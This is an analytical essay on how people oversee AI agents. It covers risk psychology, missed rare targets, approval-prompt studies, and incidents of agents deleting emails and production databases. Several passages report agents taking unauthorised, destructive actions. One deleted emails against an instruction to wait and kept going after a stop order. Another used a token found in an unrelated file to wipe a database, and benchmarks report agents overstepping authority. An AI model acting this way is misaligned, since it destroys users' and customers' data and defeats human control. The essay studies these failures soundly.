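In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people each played one of four games for 100 rounds. One game offered a choice between getting nothing and taking a gamble that won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. Participants chose the gamble in 71% of rounds, even though it lost 0.1 points a round on average. Unchecked delegation to an AI has the same structure, with a small gain nearly every time and an occasional large loss.

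People who had just taken the gamble and lost repeated it 67% of the time, compared with 78% after a win. But people who had just played safe were more likely to switch to the gamble after seeing it lose 10 points (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). Horowitz and Plonsky call this "surprise triggers change", meaning that an unexpected result makes people switch, even when it confirms that they chose well.

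Participants took the gamble most often three rounds after a loss. They then grew more cautious, and in the experiments that Erev reviews, their caution peaked 11 to 16 rounds after the loss before fading. This pattern, called the wavy recency effect, contradicts the simplest explanation of underweighting, which is that people remember recent rounds best. Hertwig and colleagues had found some support for that explanation, since the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found that such recency effects depended on people deciding for themselves when to stop sampling. Someone who stops once the latest draws look convincing will seem to have overweighted them.

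Erev explains the wave by saying that people look for earlier moments that resemble the present one and choose what worked best then. Suppose a player of the game above has reached round 64 and compares it with past rounds that followed the same three results. If the last three results were all wins, there are about 44 such rounds to learn from. If one of them was a loss, there are only about five, and those five will probably not include another loss, so the gamble looks safest just after a loss. Looking for patterns in this way is useful when results do follow a pattern. For example, if a button has paid −1, −1, −1, +2 three times in a row and has then paid −1 three more times, most people would press it next, and they may well be right.

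The timing probably does not apply to AI agents. Horowitz and Plonsky's participants took less than three seconds a round, so "three rounds later" means about eight seconds. A user whose agent fails once in 2,000 tasks also has few failures in which to look for a pattern. But as with those participants, seeing a failure may not reliably make users more careful on the tasks that follow.

Handing the decision to an AI model might not help. Horowitz and Plonsky compared people with two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the models took the same losing gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds. The models avoided the gamble immediately after a loss but went back to it almost fully one round later. Both models are from 2024 and long out of date, but a company that wants a model to use an agent's record to decide how much to trust it should test the model for the same bias.

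### What people do with AI errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, and then saw a summary with the error rate. Participants then wrote their own instructions and bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

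Bids fell as errors increased, but by less than the tool's value did. If the tool had kept the same success rate for everyone, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants may have doubted their own instructions, which would lower all the bids. Still, the people who saw the best tool undervalued it the most, so the experiment is better evidence of underuse than of overtrust. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

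This sluggishness matches the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured. The AI in their experiment was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants had unusually good feedback because they saw the correct answer after each of the ten trials in a task. Slow updating delays the loss of trust after a failure, but it also makes trust build more slowly than it should after a run of successes, which is the opposite of complacency.

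Participants' initial beliefs mattered a great deal. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began a task expecting the AI to be about 8 percentage points more accurate. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate also delegated more to it. The AI's true accuracy on one task affected their expectations for the next only through how accurate they thought it had been. When failures are so rare that experience can hardly correct an initial impression, that impression could last for years.

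Neither experiment tested failures of that kind. The lowest error rate in both was 10%, which is 200 times 1 in 2,000. If Anthis and colleagues had used a tool that failed once in 2,000 attempts, their 577 participants would have watched 5,770 attempts and seen about three failures in total. Every error also did the same small amount of harm. Anthis and colleagues told participants the error rate as well as showing them the errors, so their experiment cannot test the gap between learning from description and learning from experience. Together, the two studies show that people adjust to common errors in the right direction but too slowly. The case that people underweight rare failures of AI agents still rests mainly on the lottery experiments.

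### When people overreact

Some research on older software suggests that people overweight the failures they see. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to Biswas and colleagues, a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative. Anthis and colleagues add that people punish a tool more harshly than a human adviser for minor mistakes. If users of AI agents react like this, one deleted file could undo months of growing confidence, and users would stop underweighting failures as soon as anything went wrong.

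The experiments from 2026 do not show such a collapse. People who had seen an AI tool fail half the time still bid 21 cents to use it. But everyone in that experiment saw at least one error, so it is unknown how much the first error alone reduced the bids. Anthis and colleagues also point out that most of the earlier evidence concerns fairly simple tools, and that other researchers have found people preferring algorithms to human judgement.

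An overreaction can last because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, which Barron and Ursino discuss. Someone who burns a hand may stay away from stoves and so never learn that most of them are cold. Similarly, a user who stops delegating after an early disaster stops gathering evidence, so an unlucky first week can put them off delegating permanently. If people who suffer a severe failure tend to quit, the remaining users will mostly be people the agent has never harmed, and their enthusiasm will make it look safer than it is.

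People can also be cautious before anything has gone wrong. All 20 students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of having the agent send an email, though they generally thought the email was adequate. One student had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have paused for a person to look. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning users accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it had asked first. Eight of the students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, though the schedule was useful.

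Pochampally and colleagues do not claim to know which feature of the email caused the reaction. The email could not be unsent, it reached another person, and it had social consequences, and five tasks were too few to separate these features. They can conclude only that high stakes alone did not cause the reaction.

The students' caution is compatible with the lottery experiments because it did not come from experience. Before they began, 15 of the 20 named security and unintended actions as a concern. They could easily picture a professor opening a badly worded email. The lottery results suggest that the students would become less keen to approve each email after 200 had gone out without trouble. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code turn on full auto-approval about twice as often as new users. This fits the prediction, but the same pattern would appear if experienced users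 had correctly learned that the agent was good.

### Which mistake to expect

People are most likely to underweight rare failures when they make the same small decision many times, see the result quickly and know the risk mainly from their own use. Approving an agent's commands meets all three conditions. Each check is an immediate inconvenience, and nearly every check turns out to have been unnecessary. The tendency should be strongest for failures that users wouldn't notice, such as a leaked file, because even people who have suffered one may believe they never have.

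People are more likely to overreact to a failure when somebody describes it vividly, when they have little experience to weigh against it, or when the error is obvious and they can easily do without the tool. A manager who reads about another company's lost database may ban agents from work they do well. A new user may insist on approving every file search. Both lose some of the tool's benefit, and the bids in the diagram experiment suggest that people can undervalue a good tool even after watching it succeed nine times out of ten.

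The same programmer could make both mistakes within a year, at first worrying too much about harmless commands and later worrying too little about dangerous ones. In an office, different people may make the two mistakes at the same time. If half the staff check everything the agent does and the other half check nothing, a survey could find that their average trust in it is about right, even though hardly anyone is checking the right things.

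## Do people still catch a dangerous action when nearly every action is safe?

An approval prompt protects the user only if they read the one dangerous command properly, perhaps after several hundred harmless ones. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since at least 1950, first with people watching displays and later with people searching images for weapons or tumours.

### Watching a machine that works

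In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator spends most of the day watching for something that hardly ever happens. In a passage quoted in a 2020 blog post, also titled *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 and says that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also get less of the practice they would need to take over.

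Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency, or slackening attention, harms performance. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

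People seem to have been less watchful when performance was steady than when it changed. Users have good reasons to want a consistent AI agent, but they may watch it less closely.

When the participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, at least for half an hour at a time. They could not do this while also flying the aircraft. Few programmers supervise an agent and do nothing else, since they delegate to free up time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, adds that reviewing the finished code is no substitute for watching the agent, because the effects of its actions may not appear in the code.

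### Missing what is rarely there

An agent that asks for approval waits for an answer, so the user can't miss the prompt by looking away, as a pilot might miss a reading on a cockpit gauge. Visual search experiments are closer to this situation, because participants look at an image for as long as they like and then report whether it contains a target.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007) in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

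Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, but Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists thought every patient was real.

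The effect may get worse as targets become rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Agents could pose a similar problem, because dangerous commands take many forms, and each form is rarer than dangerous commands as a whole.

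Psychologists have several explanations for the effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual account, in which people who rarely see a target need more convincing before they report one and also stop searching sooner. They therefore find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses were hasty key presses. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Those who had to stick with their first answer missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 4% and 10%. But slowing people down does not seem to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the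 tendency to miss rare targets, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of common targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

A more recent explanation for missed rare targets is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, knowing how rare the targets were hardly improved the researchers' predictions once they knew whether someone's mind had wandered. The researchers still believe rarity has some direct effect.

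Which explanation is right matters for agents. A user who clicks too fast may realise the mistake a second later, though the agent may already have run the command, while a user whose mind has wandered may never realise it.

The effect also doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of it, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. People might therefore still notice a dangerous command if the danger were obvious.

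### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic tested this in research published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

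The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, now the default in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well regardless of session length.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits automation complacency, but it may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so most of them were apparently not reading closely near the start either.

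Using both kinds of review could help if each catches what the other misses. In the published counts, the automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would therefore have blocked only six more commands.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
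| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' failures had been independent of the automated check's, testers would have caught the same share of the 116 commands it missed as of all the others:

116 × 143/1,053 ≈ 16

Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so adding their judgement to the check would have cut its misses only to 110. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The testers and the software tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some dangerous commands resemble ordinary ones.

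The estimate is rough because six is a small number and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one unusually deceptive command could account for most of the shortfall. Even with complete independence, testers would have reduced the misses only to about 100, because they blocked so few commands of any kind.

### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Someone whose company depends on a database would presumably read more carefully. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* gives this some support, because people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because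 they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with its own automated check, which lets its agents work longer without interruption. The contest suited that check, since Anthropic built the check to block destructive and irreversible commands. This doesn't make the testers' 13.6% wrong, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with people working on projects they care about.

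Records of real work give less precise evidence. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% still contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. However, flagged sessions are not typical. Users also may never have seen some of these actions, because about half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval.

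Even a user who reads every prompt may not learn enough to judge whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run, and the user would have to open the script to see what that code does.

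### Checking code that looks fine

Faulty code often doesn't look dangerous on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work in this situation. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. One said that once an AI was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Some checked less on purpose, while others noticed they were doing it only when something went wrong, such as one whose AI had cited an article that did not exist.

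In the experiment that followed, 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. The visible defects made automatic tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the tests. In a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the total. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

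Participants readily identified the visible defects, unsurprisingly, because the comment pointed to the fault and they could not finish until the tests passed. But they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied widely by task, from 75% for the missing refunds to 8% for a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

Rarity can't explain these misses, because two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty. Participants were also still checking the work, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required tests. But often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, which was unlikely to expose the fault. They could have found the billing error by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence of the defect, but in five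 of those they looked at it and didn't realise what it meant.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and for 34 of these they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Time spent predicted success better than confidence did, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents for months may not make someone better at checking them.

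A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If caution does fade after a single success, a user whose agent fails once in 2,000 tasks will have relaxed long before the next failure.

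Showing participants their own mistakes may have helped them for longer. After the first round they saw the results for their three solutions, and in the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Practice may account for part of the improvement, and one participant had also begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Outside an experiment, users rarely get a list of the errors they missed.

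### Is it right to approve nearly everything?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. When nearly every command is safe, users should arguably approve nearly every prompt.

The reply is right about the 97% approval rate, which doesn't reveal whether users read the commands. Suppose that one command in 2,000 is dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones look suspicious to a careful reader. Out of 20,000 commands, 10 are dangerous, and 8 of those look suspicious, along with about 200 safe ones. A careful reader who refuses every suspicious command will refuse about 208 and approve 99%, which is more than the 97% that users approve. Users may also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to safety. They reject far more of the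 agent's plans than of its individual commands, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

The defender can add that attention is limited. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe an account in which people accept a model's output unverified when checking it would take more time or mental capacity than they can spare. Evans and colleagues think that the rare-target effect is "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, since someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually mistaken. Similarly, about 96% of the commands that look suspicious to the careful reader in the example are safe.

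But a command that is probably safe may still be worth refusing. If refusing a command costs $5 in lost time, refusing all 208 costs about $1,000. Reading all 20,000 commands at five seconds each takes about 28 hours, which costs about $1,700 at $60 an hour and brings the total to about $2,700. If each dangerous command would do $100,000 of damage, the refusals prevent $800,000 of it, so careful reading is worth it. If each would do only $100 of damage, the refusals prevent only $800, and the user would do better to approve everything unread. Reading is worth it once a dangerous command would do more than about $340 of damage.

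So the reply holds for an agent in a sandbox, or for system A, whose worst error costs $20. For an agent that can reach a live database, it holds only if users can't keep reading carefully enough, and the experiments suggest that many can't. A user who blocked only 5% of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in their sessions, would let through an average of 9.5 of the ten in the example.

Delegating to system B paid off only if a $1 check caught at least 83% of its database deletions. If the check caught 13.6%, the user would still lose about $345,000 over 10,000 tasks. The user may be right that nobody can read every prompt, but they then need some other protection for the database, such as a backup, before it makes sense to give the agent access to it.

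## What happens when a trusted agent fails badly?

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted part of a Meta researcher's inbox, and in April another deleted a small company's database. Both users had reasons to trust their agents and publicly described what happened.

### A test inbox and a real one

As director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Summer Yue works to make AI systems do what people want. She had been testing OpenClaw, the agent the computer science students used for everyday tasks, on a test inbox. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it worked well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. She then connected it to her real inbox, which was larger. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

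Yue used her phone to order the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it by instant message. Both safeguards, the instruction to wait and the order to stop, relied on the agent following what she wrote. Neither removed its ability to delete mail, which it didn't need to make suggestions.

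The size of the real inbox probably caused the failure. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, and the blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that the instruction to wait seems to have been lost. The small test inbox may never have triggered compaction, in which case weeks of good results there were no evidence that the agent would avoid this failure.

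The agent gave a different explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. But her question had just reminded it of the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of whether the instruction was in its working text when it deleted the mail.

Yue bore the loss herself, and it may have been small. The agent archived some of the messages instead of deleting them, so they stayed in the account, and it is unclear how many of the others she recovered. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". The same failure in a law firm's mailbox could have been far more damaging.

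### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Crane doesn't say in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how many tasks the agent had already done well. He trusted the setup because he was using what he considered the best model on sale and had given it explicit safety rules.

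The agent found login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets software send commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also be used to delete data. In nine seconds, with a single command, the agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers relied on) and the backups stored with it.

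Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he saw the deletion happen on his computer and then began getting texts because systems were going down. A person watching the screen has little chance of stopping something that fast. Aquino adds that the staging and production volumes had the same name. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken.

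The rental firms, which had not chosen to use the agent, bore much of the immediate loss. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts conflict on how much data was permanently lost. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could restore was three months old and that Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also records "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes on Railway's behalf that the company recovered everything. Railway keeps separate off-site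 backups, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

Railway has an interest in playing down the damage, but Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days later. So the early reports were right about the disruption but wrong that the data was permanently lost. Mallett and the OECD both describe a 30-hour outage, which also looks like a misreading. Crane was writing 30 hours after the deletion, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup.

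Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace or one project, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make clear which to choose. Crane seems to be wrong that there were no narrower tokens, but none on Railway's list covers only domain changes, so a token limited to the live site might have allowed the same deletion.

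The agent also happened to delete the volume through Railway's API, where deletions took effect at once. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API. PocketOS got its data back because of backups that its founder didn't know he could count on, so the failure did far less damage than he had reason to expect.

### Low-stakes tasks, high-stakes access

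The AI Incident Database's *Production database servers* page describes two more developers who reported losing live databases in July 2026. One of them, software engineer Bruno Lemos, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command. Because the test settings pointed to the live database, the command emptied the live users table.

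Two weeks later, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal website. The agent gave a tool the address of the live database instead of a "shadow" database, a scratch copy for planning changes. The tool's maker, Prisma, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The developer lost all 22 tables within about ten minutes, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, but later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the developer complains that older and weaker models had never wiped the database.

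| Case | Where the work seemed safe | What the agent damaged | How the agent reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | Test inbox | Real inbox | Yue connected it |
| PocketOS | Staging environment | Live database | A token in an unrelated file |
| Lemos | Local tests | Live database | Test settings held the live address |
| Personal website | Scratch database | Live database | The agent entered the live address |

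In all four cases, a way of working that was harmless in one setting did damage in another where more was at stake. But only Yue's case fits the simplest version of the worry, in which people watch an agent succeed at small tasks and then knowingly give it a bigger one. Lemos and PocketOS gave their agents low-stakes tasks and overlooked what the agents could reach while doing them. A user who trusted an agent with staging but not production could still have lost PocketOS's database. The website's developer had knowingly given the agent access to the live database, though presumably not to use as a scratch copy.

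Limiting access would have helped in every case, whatever the agent's failure rate. OpenAI also investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. It found that the deletions most often happened when users had given the agent full access to their computer and were running it without a sandbox, according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

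### Oversteps in one test run out of five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents exceed their authority. The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases of agents doing so. They turned these into simulated tasks and varied them to produce 286 in total. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and at least one action that the user hasn't authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

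The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three software frameworks for running agents. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. About 92% of the runs with an unauthorised action also completed the task, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have counted them as successes.

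Of the 1,315 runs that contained an overstep, 481 came from tasks in which the unauthorised action did no direct harm, such as reacting to a pull request. The other 834, about 12% of all runs, came from tasks in which it caused a recognised kind of harm, such as losing money, exposing private information or destroying files. But these categories don't measure the size of the harm. An unauthorised discount and an emptied bank account would both count as financial loss, so the study doesn't show how often agents cause severe failures.

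It does test whether agents behave differently when the stakes rise, using 91 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same instruction and forbidden action, but the action would do direct harm in only one of them. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A person who moved from a test inbox to a real one would probably take more care, but these results give users little reason to expect the same of an agent.

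Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would have been about 47%. Oversteps therefore seem to cluster, as errors did in Humanity's First Exam, with an agent overstepping repeatedly on some tasks and never on others.

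Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, since agents may ask more on some tasks than on others. The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs with an overstep, but in 214 of these it did so only after the first unauthorised action.

### Why 19.2% is not the rate in real use

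Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them, but this holds only if the user's tasks resemble those in the study. Every task in the study derives from a known failure and includes some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is a malicious message planted by a third party. The researchers also deliberately left the forbidden action possible, whereas a careful user might block it. If one real task in 100 resembled these and agents never overstepped on the rest, they would overstep on about 0.19% of real tasks, or 1 in 520.

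Nobody knows the true share of such tasks, and the study could also understate the problem. It counted only the unauthorised actions on each task's list. Its runs lasted about five minutes at most, while failures like Yue's may need a longer session or more material. The simulated user always answered promptly and refused anything outside the original instruction, which a busy person might not do.

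Small changes to a test can also change the result a lot. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code harmless requests that stated what the user had authorised, and it never overstepped. When they removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. *SNARE* (2026), another test of coding agents, found unauthorised actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks. That is very close to 19.2%, but *SNARE* used scenarios designed to provoke such actions, so the similarity is weak evidence about everyday use.

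### What kind of failure were these?

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out delegated work in a way the user didn't expect. They sorted the 6,623 cases they found into 23 categories. The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the reports, was that an agent kept running without getting anywhere.

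Yue's case fits two less common categories, instruction violation (13.0%) and "under-escalation" (4.2%), which means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. The PocketOS case fits both, and also "unsanctioned scope expansion" (7.5%), because deleting a volume was not part of the task. It might also count as circumventing security (1.3%), since the agent used a token for a purpose nobody intended, although Railway's system accepted it.

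The July cases are harder to classify. Lemos's agent ran a normal cleanup against an address that the project's own settings supplied, and the website's agent put an address in the wrong field. These could be under-escalation, since the agents arguably should have asked first. They could also be plain mistakes, because an agent could delete a database without ever knowingly exceeding its authority. Mittal and colleagues largely leave out such mistakes because they study an agent's conduct, not its competence.

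The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. The categories that people rated as more serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious, and were more willing to keep delegating, than people who only found it plausible.

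Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description-experience gap, and living through a failure does seem to make it less frightening. But the people who had experienced a failure may have had only mild ones. The study was of frequent users, so it would also have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a disaster. It therefore can't show how people respond after losing a production database.

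### What incident reports leave out

Stories of severe agent failures spread because they are striking, so the coverage doesn't show how typical such failures are. Most people who lose 200 emails don't make the news, but Yue did because of her job. Fortune (2026) reports that for one day she was the most talked about person at Meta. Crane wrote his post to get attention and invited reporters to contact him. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show.

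Near misses mostly go unreported. If the PocketOS agent's command had gone through a route with a 48-hour undo, Crane might have restored the volume in a minute and never written about it. Companies that suffer real losses may also keep quiet to protect their reputations, and some users won't notice the failure. There could therefore be far more failures than published cases.

The number of safe runs is also unknown, so we can't work out the failure rate from reported failures alone. Suppose journalists report 50 destroyed databases in a year. If agents did 100,000 tasks with access to live databases, that is one loss per 2,000 tasks, which is too many for the user who saves $20 a task and risks $100,000. If they did 100 million such tasks, it is one loss per 2 million. Even if journalists heard about only one loss in 100, the true rate would be one per 20,000, and the same user would still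 come out ahead.

Collections of incidents can't give a failure rate. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one reported, so its number of entries is not the number of failures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so its list is best used as a set of leads to check. Some widely shared stories are also hard to verify. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026, but the story is based on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

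Mittal and colleagues provide some direct evidence that public complaints are a poor guide to how common a failure is. Excessive flattery and apology made up only 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, the number of Reddit reports had almost no relation to the share of people who had experienced the failure. Memory wasn't a much better guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure when asked for one before seeing any examples.

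One well-documented case can still prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. After reading about PocketOS, other Railway customers could check what their own tokens allowed, without knowing whether such deletions happen once in 2,000 tasks or once in 2 million.

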